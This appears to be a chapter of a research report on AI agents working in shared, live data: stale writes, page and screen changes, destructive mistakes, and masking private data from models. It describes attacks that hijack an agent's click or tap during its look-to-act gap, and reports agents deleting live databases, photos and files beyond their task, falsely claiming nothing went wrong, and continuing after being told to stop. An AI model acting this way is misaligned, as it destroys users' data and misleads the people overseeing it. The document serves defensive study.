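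Li and colleagues tested actual collisions in the three coding agents described earlier. They changed a file, or a note in the agent's memory, after the agent had read it but before the agent wrote its own version. In the scripted runs, only one tool detected the change.

| Product | Its own file-writing tool | Its command tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Refused the outdated write | Overwrote the newer content |
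| Codex CLI | Overwrote the newer content | Overwrote the newer content |
| Gemini CLI | Overwrote the newer content | Overwrote the newer content |

Like the access checks, this protection covers only one tool. If the agent in Claude Code edits the ledger with a typed command or a short program, the harness does not compare versions.

When a real model controlled the agent, the other party's edit survived in all 99 valid runs (69 with files and 30 with notes). Another 12 runs gave no result because the agent's write did not complete. The model usually reread the file before writing, or added its text at the end without replacing the rest. This is good evidence that a careful model avoids most lost updates even when the harness has no check, though the true loss rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. All of the runs used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the harness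 would not protect a less careful one in five of the six cells above. Rereading also leaves a shorter gap in which the accountant can save a change before the agent writes.

### Web pages that change while the model thinks

Web pages often change without any action by the user. Jiang and colleagues recorded one example on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loaded late and covered the area a reader would have clicked. They built nine test pages with scheduled changes and added five real sites, then ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

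The changes fell into three groups. In some cases, part of the interface moved. In others, the layout stayed the same but the data changed. For example, a ticket's price rose from $500 to $700, above the $600 limit, after the agent had looked. In the remaining cases, something expired, such as a one-time login code.

| Change on the page | Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use | The other seven agents |
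|---|---|---|
| Interface moves (5 cases) | No failures | Failed every case |
| Data changes (7 cases) | Failed every case | Failed every case |
| Something expires (2 cases) | Failed every case | Failed every case |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use select an element in the page's underlying structure, so their clicks still reach a button that has moved. The other seven agents act on a screen position. Selecting the right "Buy" button does not help if the price beside it has changed, which is why every agent failed the data cases.

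The case most like the accountant's used Google Sheets, where several people can edit one spreadsheet at once. Each agent had to enter a value in a cell without conflicting with somebody else's update, and all ten failed. The failures on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap were less serious. There, an agent failed if it reported a price that was a few seconds old, which most users would hardly mind.

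Jiang and colleagues then added a check before each action to one of the vulnerable agents, a sample application from OpenAI. When the agent observes the page, the browser starts recording changes to its structure, text, links and layout. If the record contains any changes just before the agent acts, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case failed at least once without the check, and none failed with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page changes made no difference.

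The check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action. Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change the page during this gap by timing the change to the agent's usual thinking time of 10 to 15 seconds. If thinking times were spread evenly over that five-second range, the best possible success rate would be 0.13/5, or 2.6%. Changes at a fixed time succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and changes at a random time succeeded in 3 of 1,000. These rates were below 2.6% partly because thinking times sometimes fall outside that range. An attacker whose page receives thousands of visits from agents could still succeed occasionally.

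The 0% failure rate counts only actions taken on an outdated page. It doesn't include cancelled actions, which also leave the user's task unfinished. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a new advertisement, can trigger the alert, but they don't report how often this happened. If prices on a page change every few seconds and a model takes 5 to 15 seconds to choose an action, almost every action might be cancelled.

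### A different app under the agent's tap

On a phone, the whole application can change between the agent's look and its tap. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in a different paper titled *Mind the Gap*, studied agents that operate Android phones by looking at the screen and tapping. Android delivers a tap to whatever occupies that point when the tap arrives, and nothing checks that the app receiving it is the one in the agent's last screenshot. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary phone call comes in, and a tap meant to send a message answers the call instead.

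A malicious app can also exploit the gap between the agent's look and its action. Android's isolation prevents it from pressing buttons in another app, but it may bring that app to the front. If it does so after the agent looks at the screen and before the agent acts, the agent presses the button for it. The agent is again a confused deputy, but a filter for injected instructions has nothing to detect, because the attack uses no malicious text and the model's decision is correct for the screen it saw.

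Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents on 15 harmful outcomes, such as sending a text message or uninstalling an app. The average gap between an agent's look and its action ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds across agents and tasks. Redirecting a single tap succeeded every time. Although some outcomes needed several taps, each agent completed at least ten of the 15. The malicious app held none of the sensitive permissions that these actions normally require, and none of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal flagged it.

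The study did not test a defence, but it found that two common precautions made the attack easier. A forced delay before each action, intended to make the agent more careful, gave the malicious app more time. Restricting the agent to certain apps led it to return directly to the malicious one after an unexpected switch, which allowed another attempt. Confirmation dialogs worked better, with agents refusing in 59 of 60 trials, but agents approved the dialog in 34 of 60 trials when the malicious app had first displayed a plausible reason for it.

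Xu found a similar weakness on desktops. A window that was hidden when Claude Opus 4.6 took its screenshot appeared over the button before the click, and it received the click in all 45 trials. In the same position, the window received GPT-4o's click in 57.8% of trials and Qwen3.6-plus's in none, because those models clicked slightly lower. Xu expects that an attacker could move the window to suit the model.

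Just before each click, Xu's defence compares the area around the target, the whole screen and the list of open windows with what was there when the agent looked. In 180 trials with notifications and windows, it stopped every action affected by a change, gave no false alarms and took less than 0.1 seconds. It caught almost none of the attacks in which an invisible layer on a web page intercepted the click, because the screen looked identical before and after. If a person is using the computer at the same time, their typing and moving windows would probably also trigger the whole-screen comparison.

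These attacks require different levels of access. Xu assumes a malicious program that already runs in the user's desktop session. On the accountant's laptop, such a program could probably read the bank token directly, although the agent's click could also get it an approved payment. The Android app starts with far less access, so it gains much more from the agent. The attacker in Jiang's tests needs only a web page that the agent visits.

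### Atomic checks

A recheck shortens the gap, but a change can still land between the recheck and the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a PostgreSQL database with 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting a user access. In some runs another program made a change that should have stopped the operation, in others it made a harmless change, and in the rest nothing relevant changed. The program made its change at the worst possible moment, after the recheck and before the write.

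| Check before the write | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | None |
| Separate recheck | 45.5% | Not reported |
| Atomic, on any change in the database | 0% | 100% |
| Atomic, on the record's version | 0% | 80% |
| Atomic, on the facts the action depends on | 0% | 0% |

The separate recheck was as unsafe as no check. The 45.5% matches the share of runs with a harmful change, so the recheck apparently stopped none of those runs. The test was designed as a worst case. A shorter gap does reduce the risk when ordinary changes happen at random moments, as the earlier model shows.

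The safe methods were atomic, meaning that the database tested the condition and made the change in a single step, so no other change could happen in between. Each had no unsafe writes in 3,520 scripted decisions. They took negligible time, with a median of 0.10 milliseconds for the version check and 0.19 milliseconds for the check on facts.

A version check blocks the agent's write after any change to the record, even an irrelevant one. If the accountant corrects a spelling mistake in the ledger, the version number advances and the agent's write fails. The agent's tool could instead require that the invoice still has the amount the agent saw and that nobody has marked it as paid. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a check on facts allowed safe completion in 74.4% of all decisions, compared with 38.1% for the version check.

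But the check on facts only works if somebody lists the right facts. When the researchers added five hazards that their conditions did not mention, the check missed all five. For a ledger with no written rules, the version check is the safer starting point, even if it stops some harmless writes.

The harness, not the model, should also keep the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the model wrote in its request, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions across three small models. None got through when the harness recorded the number at the time of the read. In 43.7% of its proposals, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. If the accountant's agent read version 7 but wrote "8", and her edit had meanwhile moved the ledger to version 8, the agent's outdated write would pass the check.

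Browsers offer no conditional click, such as "click this button only if the price is still $500". Jiang and colleagues propose adding one, or letting an agent briefly freeze the part of a page it is about to use. Common file systems can replace a whole file in one step, but they generally have no command to replace it only if its contents are unchanged. A file tool that compares versions and then writes therefore still leaves a very short gap in which the file can change.

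A lock avoids the conflict by reserving the data before the agent reads it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) recommends locks where wasting a model call is worse than missing a chance to work on the same data at the same time. That may suit several agents working for one company, but on the accountant's laptop, a lock held from the first read to the last correction would keep her out of her ledger for almost 17 minutes.

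Conditional writes let her keep working, but a long task may fail repeatedly. With the rates assumed earlier, a write 17 minutes after the read has a 19% chance of success. An agent that redid the whole job after each refusal would need about five attempts on average. It would do better to reread each ledger entry shortly before correcting it and make the write conditional on that later read. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that share data, addresses outdated copies by making the agent reread the data or notifying it of the change. A notification can save wasted work, but if it arrives after the model has issued its tool call, only a condition on the write can stop the outdated change.

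Some actions depend on data in a different system. Suppose the agent sees in the ledger that a client has not paid and starts composing a reminder email. If the payment arrives before the agent sends the email, a version check on the ledger will not catch the change, because the agent is not writing to the ledger. The mail server does not check the ledger either, so the client receives a reminder for a bill they have already paid.

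## Accidental damage to data that people still use

An agent can also damage data when nobody attacks it and nothing changes while it works. Suppose the accountant asks her agent to delete duplicate invoices from October's folder. One supplier delivers the same order every fortnight, so two of its invoices look almost identical, and the agent deletes one of them. The agent had permission to delete files there, its view of the folder was current, and no stranger's text had misled it. She could have discarded a disposable copy and started again, but the agent was working in the live folder, so she has lost a bill that she still has to pay.

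### How agents make these mistakes

Much of the evidence on such accidents comes from public complaints. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its labels.

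In 130 reports, the model chose an action that didn't match what the user wanted. In 76 of these, it pursued the wrong goal. For example, while reorganising folders, an agent deleted years of teaching materials that it should have archived. In 50 reports, the model understood the task but applied it too widely. One user asked Copilot to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code.

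In 27 reports, the model misused a command. On Macs and Linux machines, a tilde (~) on the command line stands for the user's home folder, which usually holds their documents, pictures and settings. An agent had a reasonable plan to delete an item named "~", but it did not mark the tilde as ordinary text, so it deleted the home folder instead.

The model also failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports. It ignored an instruction in 38 of them, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the prompt. Some reports involved both. A long session can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so the harness replaces the older part with a summary. If the accountant begins by writing "never delete anything from a supplier", the summary may leave out that rule. A more obedient model wouldn't solve this problem, because it would no longer receive the rule.

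Prompt injection was a factor in only 21 reports. Failures of the harness were a factor in 218 and the model's own failures in 168, although many reports involve both. In 77 reports, agents could use typed commands to get around restrictions on the harness's file tools. Users' approval decisions were a factor in 105 reports, including 80 in which the agent's actions went ahead without individual approval.

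### What the live folder adds to the cost

In a live folder, the cost of a mistake depends on what else is there and who is using it.

A person's unfinished work is especially at risk. Git, the system programmers use to store successive versions of a project, can restore only the changes somebody has recorded in it. In one of the reports, Codex discarded a user's unrelated, unrecorded edits so that its own contribution would look clean. In another, Claude Code reset the main working folder while several copies of the agent were in use, which destroyed two days of unrecorded work. Resetting a folder is a normal way to tidy up when one party has made all the changes in it, but in a shared folder it also erases the others' unrecorded work.

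Agents can also destroy files that a sync service has moved off the computer. To save disk space, iCloud can keep a file on Apple's servers and leave an empty stub on the computer. One Cowork agent copied a set of these stubs and then deleted the originals, and the user lost 110 legal documents. Copying files before deleting them is a sensible precaution, but these copies contained no data, and comparing file names would not have revealed that.

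A sync service may also pass a deletion on to the accountant's other devices, so those devices don't protect her the way a backup would. Meanwhile, the accounting program calculates October's costs without the missing invoice, and she may use the result in a client's tax estimate.

Undoing the damage can also erase newer data. If a user restores a whole folder from last night's backup to recover an invoice the agent deleted, she loses the payments she entered this morning. To keep both, she has to know which file the agent deleted and restore only that one.

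### Consequences in 207 reported cases

Zhong and colleagues sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which somebody demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. They then analysed the consequences of the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row of the table leaves out cases with no information on that point, and one row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

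| Aspect | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Operation | 44% overwriting or other harmful writes, 39% deletion, 17% leaks of secrets |
| Harm outside the project folder | 42% (15% system files, 14% the user's other files, 13% secrets) |
| Agent's reaction | 68% continued unaware, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, 11% gave a false account |
| User's awareness | 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later, 8% remained unaware |
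| Recovery | 23% total loss, 17% partial loss, 29% recovery with substantial effort, 31% easy recovery |

So in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, some or all of the loss was permanent. Given the figures on agents' reactions, a reassuring final message is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. In one report, Copilot erased a file's contents and immediately afterwards claimed that no problems had occurred. The accountant could likewise receive the message "October is reconciled" from an agent that had deleted half of that month's data.

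These shares do not show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed over the same period. The 158 incidents could have come from a million sessions or a hundred million, a hundredfold difference in risk per session. The counts also don't show which products are riskier. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but those totals also depend on how many people use each product and how easily they can report a fault.

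People are also more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in ten seconds, so the 40% probably overstates permanent loss among all mistakes. The 8% of cases with an unaware user probably understates how common such cases are, because they came from security researchers, and a user who never notices a wrong number in a ledger doesn't report it. If agents often make small, silent errors, a collection of public complaints would miss most of them.

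Nearly a quarter of the 207 cases are exploits, so the shares include more than accidents. This affects the share for leaks most, because many of the exploits aimed to steal secrets. The reports also come mainly from programmers, who are more likely than, for example, accountants to have a version history they can restore files from. The study is good evidence that each of these failures happens, but not of how likely any of them is on a given laptop.

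### The 48,218 files behind a test copy

A case from September 2026 shows how a mistake can pass from a test copy into live data. The account rests entirely on one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer used Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. He told the agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly.

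The last job required replacing an old test copy with a new one. The old copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction looks like a normal Windows folder but leads to another folder on the computer, and these led to the live project. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, which draws on an archived copy of the post, adds that the project's own script could not refresh the test copy in place. The agent therefore wrote a cleanup script, which followed the junctions and also deleted the files they led to. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the live project.

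The script had a safeguard against following links, but accounts differ on why it failed. According to TechRadar's second article, the safeguard protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. A Czech report, volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, says the script avoided symbolic links, which Windows treats as a different kind of link from junctions. In either case, the safeguard would have looked adequate to someone who read the script without knowing how the folder was built.

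The agent lacked a disposable environment to work in. Everybody regarded its folder as disposable, but most of the files it could reach were the originals. A copy in a virtual machine without access to the live folders would have contained either real duplicates or broken links. The script also destroyed the project's version history, which was stored in the live folder. Git still listed 7,221 file paths but could no longer recover the files' contents. The developer admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly, and an up-to-date copy there would have saved most of his work.

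Unlike most agents in the 290 reports, this one noticed the damage and told the developer at once, but the files were already gone. Zhong and colleagues' collection includes an earlier case of the same hazard, in which Claude Code followed junctions during a cleanup and deleted a user's Windows profile folders.

### PocketOS and its backups

The account of the PocketOS incident comes mainly from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who described it on X in 2026. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports Crane's account and quotes Railway's response.

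According to Crane, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across a mismatched credential. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. The agent used an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to an online service. Its single request took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups, which were on the same volume.

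When Crane questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. The agent wrote this explanation afterward, so it is not a record of why the agent acted, but it fits the rest of Crane's account.

The token gave the agent more authority than its task required, because it worked on live data as well as in the test environment. If the token had been valid only for test data, the same wrong guess could not have affected the live database. Because the backups were on the same volume as the data, the deletion appeared to cause a total loss.

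Railway recovered the data. It explained that people who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. This is a soft delete, in which the service treats the data as deleted but keeps it for a set time so that it can be restored.

Soft deletion is a strong protection against this kind of mistake because it works whatever the model does. But somebody has to notice the deletion within two days. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday evening, that period may end before anyone returns to work. Soft deletion also doesn't help when an agent replaces correct records with wrong ones, and harmful writes were slightly more common than deletions in Zhong and colleagues' cases.

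### Fifteen years of family photos

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Cowork agent to organise his wife's desktop. The Indian Express' *'I nearly had a heart attack'*, citing his post on X, reports that the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then accidentally deleted a folder with 15 years of his wife's photos while trying to rename something.

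Several usual ways of recovering the photos failed. The agent had deleted them with a typed command, so they were not in the trash. Davidov's wife did not use Time Machine, Apple's backup program, and disk-recovery tools found nothing. iCloud had already synced the new folder arrangement, so the photos were missing there as well. Apple's support staff then told him that iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. When he wrote his post, tens of thousands of files were loading, so he was probably recovering much or all of the collection.

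The sync service depended on the folder, so the agent's error caused a wider loss. The service treated the agent's version as correct and updated the online copy to match. The photos survived only because the service also kept old files for a while. If Davidov had not noticed the folder was missing until six weeks later, that period would have expired.

His approval gave little protection. He had agreed to the deletion of temporary files, but the loss came from a renaming operation. The photos also belonged to his wife, who stood to lose more than he did.

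A trial run on sample data might not have revealed the problem. TechRadar's first article also describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tested an OpenClaw agent on a small practice inbox, where it worked as intended. In her real Gmail account, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop.

### Harmless requests in harmful settings

An agent can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user asks. Suppose the accountant tells her agent to send October's folder to a client, but the folder contains the settings file with her bank token. To avoid the leak, the agent has to notice the file and understand why the client should not receive it.

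*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise such hazards. Two experts wrote 300 desktop tasks with harmless-sounding instructions. In 159 tasks, the agent encounters something dangerous, such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the requested work itself causes the harm, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. The agents worked in virtual machines, so their mistakes harmed no one.

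The researchers counted only harmful outcomes, so an agent that opened a fake login page was counted as unsafe only if it entered a password there. For 250 tasks, another model, GPT-4o, judged the agent's actions against criteria written for each task. It agreed with human experts in about 96% to 98% of cases for the two systems the researchers checked. For the 50 pop-up tasks, the result depended on where the agent clicked.

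Each agent attempted every task three times, and a task counted as harmful if any attempt caused harm. Six open-source models caused harm in more than 90% of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, both from late 2025, did so in 73.0% and 48.0%. This way of counting makes the rates higher than the risk of a single attempt. Opus caused harm in at least one attempt on 144 tasks and in all three on 89, so its rate per attempt was between 36% and 42%.

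Those rates are still high, but they don't measure how often accidents happen in everyday work, because the researchers built every task around a hazard. Many tasks involve a scammer or a malicious file. In one, the user asks the agent to run a command from an email that claims to come from the IT department, and the command deletes a system file. Some of the judgements are also debatable. The test counts it as harm when a user asks to join a gambling site and the agent enters the user's details, although that may be what the user wants. The category closest to the accountant's folder is leaking data, where Sonnet caused harm in 92% of the 25 tasks and Opus in 44%.

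The timing of refusals helps to explain the results. When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step, so they were much less likely to refuse over a hazard that appeared later, such as a password halfway through a document. In the tasks with malicious setup scripts, neither Claude model read a script before running it, because both trusted the project's instructions. In other cases the model saw the problem and continued anyway. For example, Opus read abusive messages and then forwarded them, apparently treating delivery as neutral.

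Dividing a task between one model that plans the work and another that operates the screen raised the harm rate with Sonnet from 73.0% to 92.7%. Ding and colleagues repeated 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused on its own but attempted as part of such a system. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the user's original request, and in 79.1% when given the planner's list of small steps instead. A step such as "attach this file" looks harmless without the reason for sending it. The CapScope tests split work among sub-agents to limit what each one was permitted to do. Narrower permissions can contain a mistake, but a sub-agent with less context may be less likely to recognise one.

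Warnings in the prompt helped only partly. On 50 tasks where Opus had caused harm in all three attempts, an instruction to look for and refuse harmful actions cut its rate of harm from 100% to 50%. Sonnet's rate on the same tasks fell from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, a separate program that monitors an agent's screen and reasoning, reduced one open-source model's rate from 100% to 24%. However, the protected agent refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, which gives users a strong reason to switch the monitor off.

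## Why people, programs and agents need different versions of the same data

Another way to prevent a leak is to change the data before the agent reads it. If the accountant removes the bank token from the settings file, the agent can't attach it to an email by mistake, and a stranger can't get it by planting instructions in an invoice. But the accounting program needs the token from the same file to connect to the bank. In the live folder, a change that protects data from the agent also affects the other people and programs that use that data.

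One solution is to keep two versions of the data. People and ordinary programs rely on the original data, which is the exact stored content. The model gets an agent view, with parts masked, replaced or converted to another format. This works well while the agent only reads. When the agent writes, the harness has to combine the edited view with the original and can lose anything the view left out.

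### What each party needs

The table compares these needs for four items on the accountant's laptop. The last column assumes that the agent is checking October's invoices.

| Data | The accountant needs | Programs need | The agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank token in the settings file | A way to replace or cancel it | Every character, since the bank rejects anything else | Nothing |
| Suspicious email with an invoice | The whole message, including the sender's details, to judge it and keep it as evidence | The exact text, because a change can invalidate the digital signature that many emails carry | The supplier, invoice number and amount |
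| Client's address on the screen | The full address, to confirm that she has the right client | The full address in the expected format, for letters and tax forms | Usually only the position of the address field |
| Ledger spreadsheet | Layout, comments and formulas, to follow how a total came about | Formulas, cell positions and number formats | Text it can search, and the file itself when it makes a correction |

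The data an agent needs depends on the task. If the accountant asks whether the email is a scam, the agent needs the planted paragraph, which may be the best evidence. If she asks the agent to forward the email to her bank's fraud department, the bank needs the whole message. An agent that writes the forwarded copy from a cleaned view would leave out the suspicious part. A tool that forwards the stored message by its number in the mailbox keeps that part, because the text doesn't pass through the model.

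Sometimes the agent needs to compare values without knowing them. To catch the invoice with the false bank account number, it only has to see that the number differs from the one in the ledger. The view can show this difference with placeholders, which are stand-ins shown to the model instead of sensitive values. The agent can tell that ACCOUNT_1 and ACCOUNT_2 are different accounts, but it would miss the fraud if both numbers appeared as "hidden".

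Ang and colleagues argue that traditional data systems try to represent reality faithfully for human analysts, whereas an agent needs information prepared for its task. In one of their tests, a system converted long conversations into database tables of people, events and interests. An agent that queried the tables answered questions about as accurately as a leading model given the full conversations, while using about a tenth as much text. They acknowledge that no single arrangement is correct, because one task may need a timeline of a conversation and another a map of the relationships in it. A version prepared for an agent therefore works best as an addition to the original. If the accountant reorganised the ledger itself to suit the agent, her accounting program might be unable to read it.

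### Four places to alter the data

A defence can alter the data in storage or when the agent reads a file. It can also alter the transcript, the running record of messages and tool results that the harness sends to the model. Finally, it can alter the data at a network gateway, a program that passes requests from the harness to the model's provider.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) discusses three of these places for hiding private details from providers: the harness, the gateway, and a layer that replaces file paths at the source. The comparison below extends the paper's comparison to storage and file contents.

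| Place | Protects | Misses | Can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| In storage | The data in that file, from every program that opens it | Copies in backups, on other devices and in programs that are already open | The accounting program, digital signatures and the accountant's evidence |
| When the agent reads a file | The file's contents, from the model and from any command that reads through the same layer | Web pages, screenshots and the clipboard | Programs the agent starts, because they may receive the masked version too |
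| In the transcript | Any tool result that the harness can mask, including the output of commands | Values the harness doesn't recognise, and data that a command sends elsewhere directly | Tool calls that contain a placeholder |
| At the gateway | Requests from every harness that connects through it | Data that leaves by email or another route, and records kept on the laptop | Tool calls that contain a placeholder, often with less information about what each tool needs |

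Altering the stored file gives the strongest protection from the agent, because the agent can't read a value that isn't there. This can be the right choice when the accounting program can fetch the token from the operating system's password store, since the accountant can then move it there and delete it from the settings file. But if the program accepts the token only in that file, deleting it breaks the connection to the bank.

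Xia and Park prefer the harness because it handles data in both directions. It can mask a value before the text goes to the provider, then restore it by replacing the placeholder with the real value just before a tool uses it. The harness also handles data that didn't come from a file the agent opened. In one of their examples, a command that listed running programs printed one program's full command line, which contained a key for an online service. Masking the settings file would not have hidden the key in that output.

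However, masking the transcript limits what the model can see without reducing the agent's authority. A command to upload the settings file needs only the file's name, so the agent could send the token to an attacker even though the token never appeared in the transcript. Xia and Park design for a provider that answers correctly but may keep the text it receives, and they assume that the software on the user's computer is trustworthy. Masking the transcript works much better against that threat than against an attacker who can get the agent to run commands.

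Every option also depends on finding the right text. Tokens often have a recognisable format, but injected instructions can look like ordinary business writing. "Please use our new account for this payment" may be fraud, or it may come from a supplier that has changed banks. If a filter removes that sentence only from the agent view and not from the stored email, the accountant can still read it and phone the supplier to check.

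A filter that hides the right values can still miss what an agent can infer from the values it shows. In an example from Ang and colleagues, an agent asks for a department's total travel expenses, then for the same total without one employee. Each total is harmless on its own, but subtracting the second from the first gives that employee's expenses. A rule that checks one answer at a time would allow both.

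A filter can also hide details that the model needs. If it replaces a whole file path with the word "PATH", the model can't determine which folder the file is in or whether it is a PDF or a program. With generic labels like this, the four models that Xia and Park tested completed only 2.5% of 200 tasks.

### Round-trip laws for an edited view

Database designers faced a similar problem long before AI agents. A database can show a user a view calculated from stored tables, such as a staff list without salaries. If the user corrects a name in the view, the database has to update the stored tables without losing the salaries. Programming language researchers later studied pairs of functions, called lenses, that handle such edits.

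Let s be the stored data and v a view. The function get(s) produces the view from the stored data. The function put(v, s) takes a view, which the user may have edited, together with the stored data, and produces the new stored data. It needs s because the view doesn't contain the salaries. A well-behaved lens satisfies two round-trip laws:

- put(get(s), s) = s. If the user saves the view without changing anything, the stored data stays the same.
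- get(put(v, s)) = v. If the user saves an edited view and then opens it again, it looks exactly as they left it.

The laws come from work on ordinary data, but a masked file poses the same problem when an agent edits it.

Suppose the settings file contains a bank account number and a daily payment limit. The harness masks the account number. The accountant asks the agent to raise the limit from 500 to 600, and the agent rewrites the whole file with the new limit.

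| Version of the file | Account | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file, s | 40718826 | 500 |
| Agent view, get(s) | ACCOUNT_1 | 500 |
| Edited view, v | ACCOUNT_1 | 600 |
| Saved without restoration | ACCOUNT_1 | 600 |
| Saved with restoration | 40718826 | 600 |

Without restoration, the harness saves the view as it stands, so put(v, s) = v. When the accounting program next starts, it reads "ACCOUNT_1" as the account number, and the bank rejects its requests.

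This breaks the law that saving an unedited view doesn't change the stored data. Even if the agent had kept the limit at 500, saving the file would have erased the account number. The other law still holds, which makes the damage hard for the agent to detect. If the agent rereads the file to check its work, the harness finds no account number to mask and returns "ACCOUNT_1" and 600, which is what the agent wrote.

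With restoration, the harness replaces ACCOUNT_1 with the real account number before it saves the file, so this edit satisfies both laws. Restoration works only if each placeholder stands for one value and the original file doesn't already contain that placeholder as ordinary text.

A smaller edit can avoid the problem. If the agent asks a tool to replace "limit = 500" with "limit = 600", the tool can change the stored file without touching the account number. But an agent may include the neighbouring account line in its request to show where the edit belongs. The tool then searches the stored file for "ACCOUNT_1", finds nothing and rejects the edit, which leaves the account number intact but means the agent has to try again.

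Restoration can also cause a lost update. Suppose the accountant enters a new account number while the agent is working. If the harness restores the number it recorded when the agent read the file, it overwrites her new one. The agent couldn't detect the conflict by rereading the file if the harness showed both numbers as ACCOUNT_1. The harness therefore has to check the file's version before it writes, just as it would for data the agent can see.

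### Moved, copied and deleted placeholders

Restoring the original value is harder when the agent's edit affects the placeholder. Suppose the agent sorts the settings alphabetically, which moves the account line from the top of the file to the middle. A harness that restores values by position would put the account number on the wrong line, while one that restores them by name would put it wherever the placeholder is now.

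Restoring by name satisfies both laws, but neither law ensures that a number belongs in its new place. If the file lists the accountant's own account as ACCOUNT_1 and an account for clients' money as ACCOUNT_2, the agent might swap the two names by mistake. The harness would then put each number wherever its name now appears, and the accounting program could pay her office rent with clients' money.

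The agent may also copy a placeholder into another file. If that file is a second settings file, the accounting program needs the real number there. If it is a guide that the accountant will send to a client, restoring the number would disclose it to the client. ACCOUNT_1 is the same placeholder in both files, so the harness needs a rule about which destinations may receive the real number.

Copying within one file can cause a different problem if the harness numbers every occurrence separately. The agent writes ACCOUNT_1 twice but sees ACCOUNT_1 and ACCOUNT_2 the next time it reads the file. This breaks the law that a saved view should look the same when reopened, and the agent may try to correct a difference that doesn't exist in the stored data.

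If the agent deletes the account line, the same law requires the harness to delete the real number, because otherwise the line would reappear. Deleting the number is correct if the accountant asked the agent to remove an old account, but harmful if the agent dropped the line by accident while rewriting a long file. The harness can't distinguish the two cases from the edited view, which is identical in both, so it is safer to refuse the write and prompt the accountant to confirm the deletion.

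### Task success with masked screenshots

Agents that operate a screen need private information masked in images as well as text. In *GUIGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a phone agent that received masked screenshots. Qwen3-VL, a detection model chosen to run on the user's device, finds private information in each screenshot, and the system covers it with black boxes. A remote model, Gemini 3 Pro, plans the next step from the masked image, and another model works out where to tap. The masks need to contrast strongly with the background, because a box in the background colour could lead the agent to treat the space as empty.

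The researchers ran this agent on MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks, with increasing amounts of masking.

| Private information under the masks | Share of information masked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55.6% |
| High-risk items | 3.0% | 41.6% |
| High- and medium-risk items | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| Items at all risk levels | 48.0% | 3.3% |
| All risk levels, except items needed for the task | 25.5% | 8.1% |

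Masking high-risk items alone lowered task success by 14 percentage points. Also masking medium-risk items lowered it by another 34 points, although the masks covered only about an eighth of the information.

The last row should have been much closer to the unmasked result, because the masks were supposed to leave everything the task required visible. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the detector, which missed some private items and covered others that the agent needed. The experiment therefore tested the agent with this detector's masks, not with an ideal agent view. The black boxes also gave an agent that needed to type a masked address no placeholder for the system to replace with the real one.

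An earlier stage of the same study gave a much more favourable result. It compared each model's plans for original screenshots with its plans for masked ones, using GUIGuard-Bench, the study's collection of recorded phone and desktop tasks. Another model, GPT-5, rated how closely the plans matched, from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.35, so masking changed its plans little.

However, the recorded test supplied the next screenshot whatever the agent decided, so one bad step didn't affect the rest of the task. In live use, small errors build up over many steps. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the model that chose where to tap worked poorly on the altered screens. The MobileWorld figures are more relevant to anyone who wants to use masking on a live phone.

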